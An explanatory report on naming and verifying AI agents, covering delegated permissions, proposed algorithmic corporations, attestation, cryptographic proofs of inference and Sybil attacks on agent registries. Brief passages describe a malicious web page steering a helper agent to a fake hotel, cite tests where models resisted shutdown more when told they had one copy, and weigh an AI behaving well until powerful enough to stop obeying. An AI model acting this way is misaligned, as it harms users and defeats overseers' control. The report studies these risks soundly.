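5. When the payment agent finishes, it can add a closing block that records the result and the cost.

The scheme uses readable names only where they are likely to last. A long-lived agent gets a name based on a domain, such as aip:web:jamjet.dev/agents/research-analyst. A helper gets a self-certifying identifier, its public key. Nobody has to read this key because the chain of handovers leads back to a named agent. Each handover adds 340 to 380 bytes, and software can check a chain of five in under a millisecond.

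An agent has a harder time passing on only part of its authority with a JSON Web Token, a common kind of signed permission. Altering the token invalidates its signature, so the agent has to obtain or create another one. Macaroons, an earlier design, let the holder add restrictions, but each verifier needs the secret used to create the token and could use that secret to forge tokens.

Goswami's proposal also distinguishes agents by their configuration, using a hash of each agent's prompt, tools and settings. If an attacker rewrites the prompt, the hash changes and the agent loses its permission. The proposal gives every agent a separate key, even when several run inside one program, but two exact copies would still have the same hash. The hash doesn't cover model weights, so an operator could presumably switch models without changing it unless the settings include the model's version.

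A chain can fail in several places even when every signature is valid. The hotel may not understand the permissions. Otsuka and colleagues note that services lack a shared vocabulary for comparing permissions. If one block permits "travel purchases" and the next permits "reservation changes", software has no agreed way to decide whether the second is narrower.

Copies can also overspend a shared limit. Suppose the payment agent runs as ten copies, all with the same key and chain, and each pays a $150 deposit to a different hotel. Each hotel sees a valid permission, but the traveller has spent $1,500 against a limit of $600. The hotels can't detect this from the signatures. Someone who sees all the payments, such as the traveller's bank, would have to keep a running total.

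The chain also depends on agents recording their handovers. If a helper passes its private key to another agent instead of adding a block, the chain doesn't show the change. The chain also makes no difference if a service doesn't check it. *AIP* cites a security scan of about 2,000 servers that connect agents to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard. The scan found that all of them lacked authentication.

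Finally, a helper can misuse a permission without exceeding it. If a malicious web page leads the helper to choose a fake hotel, the traveller loses a $150 deposit that was within the limit. Narrow permissions are still worth using because they reduce how much the traveller can lose.

### Which human and which AI

A chain that leads back to Acme provides what Arbel and colleagues call thin identity, but not thick identity, which would also single out the AI that acted. They want both because the responsible human may be abroad, bankrupt or unable to watch everything an agent does. They compare this to a Walmart employee who kills someone for private reasons. If the law could punish only Walmart, it could not punish the person best placed to prevent the killing.

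They use identical twins to explain why copies make thick identity difficult. Nobody can tell Anna from Betty, so Anna gets the blame when Betty does wrong. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna doesn't deter Betty. If both twins are content as long as either gets what she wants, the law has to punish both to deter either. The shop's 500 instances could likewise count as one agent or as 500, depending on whether they pursue a common goal, and nobody could tell which from any arrangement of keys.

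The proposed algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, would be a human-owned legal entity that could own property, sign contracts and be a party to lawsuits. An AI manager would hold its main private key and issue limited tokens to other AIs, such as one allowing an instance to spend up to $100. A bank or hotel would check each token against a public registry of A-corps, their owners and their keys, without having to decide whether today's instance was the same AI as yesterday's. Any act with a valid token would count as the A-corp's act, and the A-corp could not escape responsibility by blaming the AI that used the token.

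The registry covers thin identity directly, since it leads to a human owner. Thick identity is supposed to develop through competition. AIs need money and computing power to pursue any goal, and the A-corp holds both. A manager that gave broad powers to an AI with different goals could lose everything, so it would have reason to share control only with AIs whose goals it trusts. A-corps whose managers chose badly would run out of resources and disappear. Arbel and colleagues predict that the survivors would behave like single agents that respond to fines and lawsuits.

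Under the A-corp proposal, the best identifier for an A-corp would probably be an arbitrary string of letters and digits, like a passport number, because ordinary names invite mistakes. People can't easily read or remember such strings, but under the proposal, software would check one in every transaction. The proposal also advises against a blockchain because it calls for government involvement and known owners. Customers would need a readable name as well, just as companies now have both a trade name and a registration number.

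Arbel and colleagues respond to the objection that they treat AIs like people who fear punishment. They say an AI needs only to act as if it were pursuing goals, whether or not it feels anything. That is reasonable, but the scheme still depends on how reliably AIs respond to losing resources.

A more serious worry is that an AI might use an A-corp to gather resources, behaving well until it was powerful enough to stop obeying. They answer that A-corps would keep those resources where courts could seize them, and that other A-corps would have an interest in defending the legal order. This might deter gradual misconduct, but seizing assets does little to stop an AI that needs to succeed only once.

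They also consider the danger that A-corps could accumulate so much wealth that humans lose control of the economy. They reply that governments could tax A-corps or ban them from critical sectors. That assumes voters and governments would still have the power to enforce those rules.

The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued that businesses run by algorithms should be banned because they would mostly be useful for crime. LoPucki is sceptical partly because such businesses could move to whichever country regulates them least. Arbel and colleagues respond that governments could require these businesses to register before getting access to American markets and computing power. That might work for a business that wants to trade openly, but less well for one that can hide.

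Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that a human owner whose interests differ from the AI's could take all the A-corp's assets and close it. They suggest that an owner of a successful A-corp might instead let its AIs spend some money on their own goals, as a kind of salary. Without an arrangement like this, an AI would have less reason to protect the A-corp's money.

Stolen keys may be an even bigger problem for A-corps than for the shop. If legal authority depends only on the credential, a thief with the main key can sell the A-corp's property or bind it to a contract, and the thief's decisions will legally count as the A-corp's own. A court could make an exception for theft, but it would then have to investigate who had used the key, which is the question the credential was meant to settle.

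### Where one AI ends and another begins

Philosophers have been asking a related question, whether anything in a language model counts as one continuing individual. According to Loi, Douglas and colleagues (2026) find six coherent ways to draw the boundary of an AI's self: its weights, one instance, a collective, a lineage of models, a character, or a whole system with its surrounding tools and memory. They also tested whether models could adopt these boundaries and whether doing so affected their behaviour. Loi cautions that a model's ability to adopt a boundary doesn't make that boundary the true one.

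In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) explain that hardware is a poor boundary between one AI individual and another, because a service may process one step of a conversation in New York and the next in Texas, while a single chip handles several people's conversations at once. They prefer the "virtual instance", a model as it runs in one conversation, wherever the computing takes place. They also take seriously two boundaries based on persona, the stable character a model adopts. One counts the persona in each conversation as a separate individual, and the other counts the same persona in the same model as one individual across conversations.

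Beckmann and Butlin's main evidence for the virtual instance is that a model stores intermediate results as it processes each piece of text, and later steps can use them. In Llama 3 70B, an older and fairly small model, the prediction made at the 101st piece of text draws on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 links to earlier results. Beckmann and Butlin argue that these links connect the steps far more closely than the written transcript could.

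Philosophers disagree about what happens when a service switches models partway through a conversation. On one view, the first virtual instance ends and another begins. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers holds that people talk to virtual entities tied to threads of conversational memory, and Beckmann and Butlin explain that such a thread can continue through a change of model. Keeling and Street (2026) describe the opposing view of Jonathan Birch, who thinks the continuing character users imagine doesn't exist, partly because several models may produce its words.

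A naming system doesn't have to settle whether any of these things has a mind. But the debate shows that an honest operator may have no single answer to "which model is this?", because two models may have written different parts of one conversation. A name meant to identify the model would then have to change partway through, or the record would have to list both.

The boundary could also affect behaviour. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research, which studies risky behaviour in AI. In these tests, models that already tended to resist shutdown did so more often when told that a computer hosted their only copy. This suggests that some models' behaviour depends on whether other copies exist. So 500 instances may behave differently if their operator tells them that they are one agent than if it tells each that it is on its own.

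### Should a name follow the operator, the model or the memory?

One argument for having the name identify the operator is that the operator can pay a refund or stop the agent. Acme remains responsible when it runs another hundred instances or installs a better model, so travel@acme.example can stay the same. Customers are also more likely to already know the operator's name than any other. But an operator's name can conceal important changes. A hospital that approved an agent after testing it would want to know if the supplier had replaced the model, even though the supplier was still responsible.

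A name that follows the model would be more useful to the hospital, because test results apply to particular weights. Otsuka and colleagues describe a framework that puts a hash of the model's parameters and its software version in the identity record, so any change to the model invalidates the identity. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* objects that this framework relies on an outside issuer to confirm the hash. An attacker who compromised the issuer could have it approve a different model.

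*Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) ties the two together more closely by computing a small neural network's weights, *W*, from the agent's private key, *sk*. The formula is *W* = HKDF(*sk*, *tag*), where *tag* is a label and HKDF is a standard function for deriving new secrets from an existing one. A cryptographic proof commits the agent to these weights when it starts. A public blockchain then checks every later step against that commitment and rejects any substitute network.

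This neatly solves the problem of model swaps, but it makes key theft more damaging, because anyone with the private key and the label can recompute the weights. It also seems unsuitable for most commercial agents, because their weights come from long training on data and an operator could hardly find a key that produces them.

Even a perfect name for a model would not help the traveller much, because thousands of operators, including fraudsters, can run the same weights. Every correction to the model would also give it a new name, and customers would have to learn that name or trust someone to link it to the old one.

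The case for having a name identify an agent's memory is strongest when people have a continuing relationship with the agent. Hotel staff who have spent a week negotiating a group booking with an agent want to reach the instance that has the terms in its memory. Someone who talks to an AI companion every evening may care more about their shared history than about the company behind it or the model's weights. Loi suggests that such a person may be attached to a recognisable character, which could continue even when nobody can say whether the underlying system is the same.

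But memories are as easy to copy as weights. If Acme duplicates the hotel's negotiating agent on Thursday, both copies remember the same discussion up to that point and have an equal claim to the name. *Agent Identity Fork* (ClawSouls, 2026) describes how copies of one persona then diverge as they accumulate different memories and preferences. A naming system could give each branch a new number, as Chan and colleagues proposed for chat sessions, but people would not remember those numbers.

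Whether a name identifies an agent's model, its memory or its operator matters when the agent is sold. Suppose Acme sells its booking agent to a rival, including the model and everything the agent remembers about its customers. The agent's name would have to change if it identified the operator, but would stay the same if it identified the model or the memory. If the name stayed the same, customers might not notice that another company now held their details and received their payments.

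For an agent that handles money, the readable name should stay with the operator. The model version and session number can go in a signed record that software keeps for audits and disputes. An AI companion is a harder case, because its user may want the name to stay with the memories after a sale. Even then, the user would need to know who had bought the memories.

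## Can anyone prove which model is running behind a name?

A signed record of the model version is accurate only if the operator fills it in honestly. None of the four agent naming schemes checks the model's weights, and Courtney and colleagues leave that check to future work. A hospital that has tested and approved an agent called intake@supplier.example may want to know whether the supplier still runs the same model. It could ask for evidence from the chip that runs the model, look for changes in the agent's answers, or demand a mathematical proof of how the model produced them.

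### What the chip signs

In remote attestation, a chip signs a statement about which software it has loaded. This depends on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the processor that even the machine's operating system cannot read or change. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) lists versions from Intel, AMD and Arm, and NVIDIA has added similar protection to its recent AI chips.

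The hospital's check could go like this, with *H* again standing for a hash function:

1. As the supplier's software loads, the chip hashes each piece into a running value. After piece *i*, the value is *m*ᵢ = *H*(*m*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ pieceᵢ). The last value, *m*, is the measurement.
2. The loaded software hashes the file of model weights to get *w*.
3. The software creates a key pair inside the protected area and keeps the private key there. The public key is *pk*.
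4. The hospital's software sends a fresh random number, *c*.
5. The chip signs *m* and *H*(*pk* ‖ *w* ‖ *c*) with a key that its maker has certified. The supplier sends this report to the hospital along with *pk* and *w*.
6. The hospital's software checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate, recomputes the second hash, and compares *m* and *w* with the values it expects.

Changing one instruction in the software would change *m*. But in this design the chip measures only the software, so the hospital can rely on *w* only if that software runs the weights it has hashed.

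*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a design that saves time in two ways. It hashes the model's weights once at startup, because hashing them for every question would be slow. The chip then certifies a key that can sign later statements much faster than the chip could. The protection slows the model only slightly when many requests arrive at once. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran an 8-billion-parameter model on one NVIDIA H100 with 64 simultaneous requests and measured 943 tokens (pieces of text) a second with protection and 971 without it. With a single request, the loss was about 15%.

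### From the name to the weights

The supplier can now connect *pk* to the agent's name. The private key cannot leave the chip, so in this design each restart creates a new one. Like the shop with 500 instances, the supplier could publish one lasting issuing key under intake@supplier.example and use it to certify each new *pk*. The hospital can trace a message signed with the chip's key back to particular software and weights.

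| Link | Evidence | What could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Name to key | The binding and the certificate | Someone takes over the domain or the issuing key |
| Key to software | The chip's signed report | Someone obtains a chip's signing key, or the chip maker signs a false report |
| Software to weights | The hash *w* | The software hashes one file and runs another |
| Weights to test results | A statement from whoever tested them | The tester is careless or dishonest |

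A journal app from the company sol pbc makes some of these checks automatically, according to *confidential processing* (jer and extro, 2026). The app can send work to a machine in Microsoft's cloud if the user's computer is too small. Before it sends anything, it verifies AMD's signature on the processor's report, a fresh statement of what the machine loaded at startup, and separate evidence from the NVIDIA chip. It also rejects old firmware. The expected values are part of the app's open-source release, so the company can't change them without publishing a new release that anyone can inspect. If any check fails, the app sends nothing.

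### What attestation leaves out

The hash *w* doesn't cover the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model. The supplier could tell the agent to recommend a particular clinic without changing *w*. *Trusted Model Environment* includes the system prompt in what it attests. Goswami's hash of an agent's prompt, tools and settings could serve the same purpose, and the design has an optional mode that uses protected hardware. But a hash of the list of tools doesn't cover what a tool does on somebody else's server. If the agent looks up drug interactions in an outside database, the database's owner can change the answers without affecting any measurement.

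A dishonest supplier could also use one machine running the promised model to answer attestation challenges, while sending the hospital's questions to a cheaper model elsewhere. The hospital can prevent this by accepting only replies signed with the attested key. But the measured software could itself forward questions to another machine and sign whatever comes back. An auditor could detect this by reading the source code, if the supplier publishes it and the auditor can rebuild it and get the same *m*.

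The measurement also doesn't show what happens after the software has loaded. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) makes this point about attestation in general. An attacker might exploit a bug in the approved software and take control of it while *m* stays the same. The paper describes a stricter method for small devices, in which the chip monitors one computation and signs evidence only if nothing tampered with that computation.

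The hospital must also trust the chip maker's keys and firmware. Researchers have broken some of this hardware after gaining physical access to it, and the makers have generally responded that they did not design it to resist such attacks. According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, the declared protection of NVIDIA's H100 excludes sophisticated physical attacks. That limit is reasonable against a distant hacker, but here the supplier may be dishonest and may own the machine. The hospital would be safer if a cloud company kept the machine in its own data centre and denied the supplier physical access.

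If a model's weights are public, the hospital can download them and compute *w* itself. With a closed model, only the developer and anyone it trusts with the weights can do this, so outsiders can't tell whether the published value belongs to the advertised model or a cheaper one. The hospital can still record *w* during its own tests and check later that it hasn't changed, which may be all it needs.

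Developers may become more willing to let customers run closed models on the customers' own machines. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* describes a format in which the developer states which serving software may receive its weights, and the customer's machine must prove it runs that software before getting access. The hospital could then control the machine but still could not examine the weights. The format is at an early stage. Its public demonstration uses made-up evidence instead of reports from real chips, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*.

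### Testing a service from outside

If the supplier refuses to provide attestation, the hospital can look for signs of a different model in the answers. Cai and colleagues tested several ways of doing this, aimed at companies that sell access to one model and secretly serve another, often a smaller one or a compressed copy that stores each weight with fewer bits. A service that runs the advertised model should produce the same range of answers as a trusted copy of that model.

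Researchers trained classifiers to recognise compressed models by their writing. For each version of four models, they used 10,000 training samples and 1,000 test samples. The classifiers were right between 48.7% and 51.7% of the time, no better than chance. In earlier work they cite, the same kind of classifier was about 98% accurate at telling unrelated models apart and about 80% accurate with larger and smaller models from one series. Such tests can therefore detect when an unrelated model has been substituted, and often when a larger or smaller model from the same series has, but not when the substitute is a compressed version of the same model.

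Asking a model to identify itself is also unreliable. The models usually gave their family and developer, but fewer than 5% of direct questions about their size or compression got a reliable answer. An operator can also put a false identity in the system prompt. When the researchers told another company's model that it was Meta's LLaMA, the model often repeated the claim.

A statistical test compares many answers to the same prompts. Let *x* and *x*′ be answers from the service, *y* and *y*′ answers from the trusted copy, and *k* the number of positions at which two answers have the same token. The test computes

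MMD² = E[*k*(*x*, *x*′)] + E[*k*(*y*, *y*′)] − 2E[*k*(*x*, *y*)],

where E means the average. If both sources produce the same range of answers, the result should be close to zero. To find out how large a value chance alone can produce, the software shuffles the two sets together 1,000 times and recalculates.

Cai and colleagues set the test to wrongly flag an honest service 5% of the time. On smaller models, it detected fewer than 20% of complete substitutions by a compressed copy. It did better on larger models, but when only a fifth of the answers came from the substitute, the detection rate fell to about 5%, the same as the false-alarm rate. Ordinary software differences can also trigger the test. Even when the researchers set models to always choose the most likely token, answers from commercial services never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies across 100 prompts.

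Standard exams were no better at detecting compression. The original Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters scored 78.17% on a general knowledge exam, and its compressed version scored 77.84%. A dishonest provider could also recognise well-known exam questions and send only those to the genuine model.

The best signal came from log-probabilities, which measure how likely the model was to produce each token. They are sensitive enough to reveal compression or a minor version change, but the tester needs a trusted copy of the model for comparison. In March 2025, four of the eleven services that Cai and colleagues examined did not provide them. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) instead has the provider send compact hashes of the model's intermediate results. In the paper's experiments, this method caught every change of model, prompt or numerical precision. The checker has to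 rerun the computation with the real weights, so the method does not help customers of closed models.

Newer tests are designed to work without the weights. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) examines resellers that pass requests to other companies' models. It builds a fingerprint of each claimed model from a reference service's answers, using 16 models from 10 families, and tries to estimate what share of requests a reseller has sent to a substitute. An agent would be harder for the hospital to test than a bare model, because the hospital may see only a finished form or a short message, and that output also depends on the supplier's prompt and tools.

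### Proving the computation

A cryptographic proof of inference (running a trained model) removes the need to trust the chip. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, a short value that it can't later match to different weights. For each reply, it attaches a proof that the committed model produced those tokens from that prompt. The hospital can check the proof on an ordinary computer without seeing the weights. The supplier could publish the commitment under intake@supplier.example, as it would a key.

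To make a proof, the software writes the model's calculations as equations between polynomials and tests them at random points. Two different polynomials of degree *d* have the same value at no more than *d* points. If *d* is 2²⁰ (about a million) and there are 2¹²⁴ points to choose from, a false equation passes one test with probability at most 2⁻¹⁰⁴. The verifier can therefore detect a false calculation without repeating its billions of steps.

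Proofs of which model produced a reply used to be far too slow to be practical. *DiFR* (2025) repeated an estimate that proving a 2,000-token reply from a 13-billion-parameter model would take about 18 days. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, which it built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof for the model Anthropic tested took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives the example of a routing service that secretly substitutes another model to save money.

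The table compares FlashProve with zkLLM, a 2024 system, and Sable, which Solberg introduced later in November (*Sable*, 2026). The zkLLM figures come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). Most of the FlashProve figures come from Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), but its time for a single request comes from *Maverick* (2026), which presents another way to check a model's work.

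| System | Model | Time to prove | Proof size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds for one run | 183 kB | 2.4 seconds |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion active per token | 59 seconds for a 1,024-token request, or about 9 seconds each in a batch of 24 | 19 MB | 17 to 21 seconds |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 141 MB | 19 seconds |

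FlashProve uses 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model. With Sable, proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, and a 4,096-token proof costs about 6.4 cents. Few providers would increase their computing bill this much for every message, but 6.4 cents is little to pay when a reply leads to a medical decision or a large payment.

The hospital could also ask for proofs of a random sample of replies, as long as the supplier doesn't know in advance which ones it will choose. Suppose the supplier signs every reply but uses a cheaper model for one in ten. If the hospital later demands proofs of 20 replies, the chance that at least one came from the cheaper model is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. At 72 times the normal cost, proving one reply in a thousand would add about 7% to the supplier's GPU bill.

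The proofs differ in how much of a reply they cover. Solberg explains that FlashProve by default checks only one token, the model's most likely next one. An optional mode checks every token in a stored reply against a looser standard. FlashProve doesn't check the random choices that models usually make between likely tokens, and if a provider cuts a reply short, the proof is still valid for the shorter reply. Sable covers every token, the random choices and the point at which the model stops. But each Sable proof reveals a little about the model's weights, and about 20,000 proofs would expose a closed model, so Solberg recommends the present version only for open models.

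Both systems also prove that a slightly altered version of the model ran, rather than the original. A proof needs arithmetic that always gives the same result, but rounding on ordinary AI chips varies with the hardware and with how many requests are processed together. The provider therefore has to serve a version that uses only whole numbers. In 86.3% of positions, Sable's version of Qwen2.5 had the same most likely token as the original. The whole-number versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.6 points of the originals on a general knowledge exam. A hospital that relied on published test results for the original would have to decide whether the altered version is close enough, or repeat the tests on it.

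Another difficulty is that a supplier may not want to reveal its system prompt to a hospital that checks the proof. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) proposes proofs that would cover a closed model's hidden prompt and reasoning without disclosing them, and would let providers keep their usual number formats. One version took 450 seconds to prove a computation with a model of only 0.6 billion parameters, and Song has not yet finished proving that this version keeps everything secret.

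Maverick, which is unrelated to the Llama model of that name, has the customer do more of the work. The customer's computer checks the server's multiplications using a stored set of values derived from the model's weights. For Llama 4, these values take up 3.3 GB, compared with about 400 GB for the full weights, and the server does no extra work. This arrangement could suit a hospital better than a traveller with a phone.

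None of these methods proves what an agent does with the model's output. A supplier could prove that the approved model wrote "do not book the appointment" and then have its own software book it anyway. To rule that out, the hospital would also need attestation of the surrounding software, or a signed record that links each action to the text the model was proved to have written.

### What AI services offered in 2026

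Most companies that offered attestation in 2026 sold it as a privacy feature to customers who wanted to know that nobody could read their prompts. The same evidence can also show which software is running and, if it includes the weights, which model.

| Service | Position in 2026 | What a customer could check |
|---|---|---|
| sol pbc | Runs its model on attested machines | The app checks the processor, the startup record and the AI chip |
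| Phala, NEAR AI and Venice | Advertise protected hardware | The chip's report, against published fingerprints of the code |
| Cohere's Model Vault | Added protected hardware in September | Auditors should be able to check the serving software once Cohere publishes it |
| OpenAI | Said in November that it was testing private inference | Nothing yet in general use |
| Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock | Did not offer attestation through their model services in September | Nothing about the model |

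The details about Cohere come from Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, and those about Google and Amazon from *Beyond Training* (2026). *Beyond Training* found that OpenAI and Anthropic did not document such a service, although Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, cites earlier white papers on the subject from both companies. *Beyond Training* estimates that providers could comply within two or three years if a regulator required attestation, since large cloud companies already sell the underlying technology.

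Miller explains that public logs can store the chips' reports and a record of changes to the code, so an auditor can check later what ran on a particular day. That would help the hospital investigate a bad recommendation from months ago. But a reseller may stand between the customer and the protected machine. A customer who lets the reseller check the report has to trust the reseller, much as cryptocurrency users trust the gateways that read a blockchain for them.

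Customers of these services still have reason to be careful. The security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who used them. OpenRouter, which passes requests to many providers, then disconnected three. Miller reports that one was apparently Phala, which runs only on protected hardware. Whatever the cause, attestation covers only the protected machine, and prompts may pass through other computers first.

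Closed models remain the hardest case in practice. *From Models to Services*, a November 2026 review, still lists verifying a closed model's identity cheaply and at full production scale as an open problem.

### Whose tests does the hash refer to?

Suppose a traveller's phone shows that travel@acme.example is running a model whose hash matches the published value. If Acme published that value, the traveller has learned only that Acme is running the model it says it is. That model could still be careless with money or easy for a fraudster to manipulate. The hospital can connect the hash to results from its own tests of the agent, but a traveller can't run such tests before booking a hotel.

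Someone the traveller trusts would have to do the testing. A consumer organisation could test a booking agent and sign a statement with the hash of the weights, the system prompt, the list of tools and the date. The traveller's phone could compare these with the attestation and show "Tested by" and the organisation's name, so the traveller would never need to see the hash. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, makes a related case for proving which version is running, so that an auditor or user could tell whether it is the one outside evaluators tested or a modified one to which their results no longer apply.

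Evaluation and attestation complement each other. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) points out that adversarial testing finds only the kinds of problems testers already know to look for, and cannot show whether a service is running the intended version. Attestation can show which version is running, but it cannot make up for poor tests.

Updates make this expensive, because if Acme changes its model or prompt every week, the consumer organisation would need to examine 52 versions a year or decide which changes are small enough to approve without a full test. Acme could keep an older, tested version for payments and use newer ones for less risky work. If nobody the traveller trusts has tested the current version, the phone should show nothing about the model, because many people would take a tick beside a matching hash to mean the agent was safe.

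## What stops one operator from creating thousands of named agents?

A traveller can use a tester's approval, a matching hash and a valid signature to check a single agent. But people also consider how many agents agree. Suppose a traveller asks about a hotel in Lisbon, and 200 agents with different names all recommend it. Every name leads to the right key and every signature is valid, yet the hotel's owner could be running all 200. This is the Sybil attack that Kaminsky described to Swartz, in which one party poses as many.

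### Why tests and vouching fail

Douceur argued in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that in practice nobody can prevent one party from creating many identities in a large system without a trusted authority that ensures each party has only one. Without such an authority, a participant who meets two unfamiliar identities can either test whether they belong to different parties or rely on others to vouch for them.

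A verifier can test whether identities are separate by giving each one work that a single party could not do for two at once. For example, it can send each identity a fresh random number and a time limit for solving a hash puzzle, like the one people had to solve to add a line to Swartz's scroll. But the puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest participant. If a phone takes a minute to solve it, an operator with a thousand times the phone's computing power can solve a thousand puzzles in that minute and pass as a thousand agents.

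The verifier also has to test all the agents at the same time. Otherwise the operator can solve a puzzle for one agent, then use the same computer for the next, and so present an unlimited number of agents. Douceur considered making each identity store a large amount of unique data and repeatedly checking that the data is still there. This would eventually catch the operator, but it would also take up most of every honest participant's storage.

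Vouching has similar problems. Suppose software accepts any agent that five accepted agents vouch for. An operator that gets five of its own agents accepted can have them vouch for any number of others. Even an operator with one slow computer can get many identities accepted if honest participants run their tests at different times. With 10,000 honest participants, the operator can present a different identity to each group of five. Each group will vouch for the identity it tested, which gives the operator 10,000 ÷ 5 = 2,000 identities.

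To prevent this, all participants would therefore need nearly equal resources, they would all have to test one another at the same time, and the number of participants required to vouch for a newcomer would have to exceed the number who are dishonest. Douceur concluded that no large system could meet these conditions. Agents seem especially unlikely to meet the first, since one may run on a phone and another in a data centre.

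Douceur also pointed out that some systems rely on an authority without making it obvious. Systems that use DNS names rely on ICANN, and systems that use keys built into hardware rely on the company behind the hardware. Such an authority helps only if it limits how many identities each party gets. Domain sellers generally set no limit beyond what a customer can pay for.

### Starting again under a clean name

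An operator can also use names one after another, dropping a name when its agent gets bad reviews and returning as a newcomer. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied this problem with a game in which random pairs of players meet each round. If both cooperate, each gets one point. If one cheats and the other cooperates, the cheater gets two points and the cooperator loses one. If both cheat, neither gets anything. Everyone can see the history of every name, but anyone can take a new name for free.

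If established players trusted newcomers, a player could cheat, change names and cheat again. Newcomers therefore have to "pay their dues", meaning established players treat them badly often enough to make starting again unattractive. Friedman and Resnick give the example of an eBay seller who might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear but send goods to an established buyer immediately.

They proved that when there are many players who occasionally make mistakes, no other stable arrangement does significantly better. If a fraction *α* of the players leaves each round and newcomers replace them, the average score falls from 1 to about 1 − *α*/(2 − *α*). The loss is about 5% if a tenth leave each round and 11% if a fifth do. Turnover would presumably be higher still with agents that operators create for a single job. An honest new travel company would bear part of this loss, for example if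 hotels demanded full payment in advance from its agent.

### Moltbook's 1.5 million agents

Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post, comment and vote, attracted wide attention in early 2026. Popular agents build up a score called karma. The site advertised 1.5 million registered agents, but *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the cloud security company Wiz, found only about 17,000 human owners behind them, an average of 88 agents each.

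The figures came from Moltbook's database. Wiz's researchers browsed the site as ordinary visitors and found a database key in the code that the site sends to every browser. Such a key is safe to publish if the database restricts what each visitor can read, but Moltbook had not set up those restrictions, so the researchers could read the tables of agents and owners. They reported the flaw on 31 January, and Moltbook fixed the last part of it a few hours later.

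Nothing stopped anyone from registering millions of agents with a short loop of code, and the site had no way to check whether an AI or a person had written a post.

The ratio of 88 to one shows that there were far more named agents than owners, but it is only a rough measure of agents per person. Wiz counted owners' accounts, and one person may have had several, so the number of people could be lower. The ratio is also an average, and most owners may have had one or two agents while a few had many thousands. Roytburg (2026), reporting the finding in Fortune, wrote that the vast majority of the agents were not autonomous at all. The ratio doesn't establish that, because someone could own 88 agents that all run without supervision.

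The database also exposed the access token of every agent, so one intruder could have posted under any of the 1.5 million names. Key pairs would have prevented this, as long as the site stored only the public keys. But owners could still have created just as many agents, because a computer can create 88 key pairs in a fraction of a second.

### The price of 10,000 names

The cost of a Sybil attack depends on who issues the names. The table assumes $10 a year for a domain and $30 for a security key, a small device that plugs into a computer. The .eth figure is the current price for names of five or more letters, excluding transaction fees.

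| Rule for getting a name | Cost of 10,000 names |
|---|---|
| Each agent needs its own domain | $100,000 a year |
| Each agent needs its own .eth name | $50,000 a year |
| Agents can share one domain, as in agent1.acme.example | $10 a year |
| An open provider gives names to anyone | Nothing |
| A provider allows 20 free names an hour from each internet address | Nothing, but 21 days from one address |
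| Each agent needs its own security key | $300,000, paid once |

An operator with 500 internet addresses could get round the hourly limit and have all 10,000 names within an hour.

Names under one domain are cheap, but they visibly share that domain. If 10,000 names all end in acme.example, the traveller's software can count them as one party. The same rule would also count thousands of unrelated customers of a hosting company as one party, and an operator with $100,000 to spend could still appear as 10,000 parties by buying separate domains. Counting domains is therefore better than counting names, but it favours operators with money.

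### Empty and duplicate entries

Registration is cheap and open to all in the ERC-8004 registries, which number agents on Ethereum and related blockchains, and many agents have registered. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined all 173,473 agents registered on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) put the number of agent identities in blockchain-based markets at more than 550,000 by October.

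| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| No link to a description | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Valid description and at least one service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Share held by the top 1% of wallets | 58.5% | 12.1% | 54.9% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |

Xiong and colleagues found only 14,530 different descriptions among the 98,702 agents with usable ones, and the 50 most common covered 77.3% of those agents. On Ethereum, 446 bulk transactions created 15,607 agents, nearly half the total.

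Not all of this is evidence of deception. An operator may reserve a number before its agent is ready, and some platforms register agents for their customers. An account linked to one platform, Nookplot, received 6,975 agents and passed 6,909 of them on to different addresses. Ownership can also look more widely spread than it is. It looks widely spread on BNB Smart Chain, but two templates account for 85.2% of the agents there with usable descriptions. Those agents could belong to thousands of customers of the same products or to a few operators with thousands of wallets, and counting wallets can't distinguish the two cases.

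The evidence of manipulation is stronger in the reviews. The registry stops owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can do it from a new wallet. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's wallet to whoever first put money into it and flagged groups with a common source. This method can wrongly flag unrelated people who got their first coins from the same place. But on Base, 93.8% of reviewers had never made the kind of payment that agents there usually accept, so they were probably not ordinary customers. Without the flagged reviews, 86.8% of the rated agents on Base would have no reviews.

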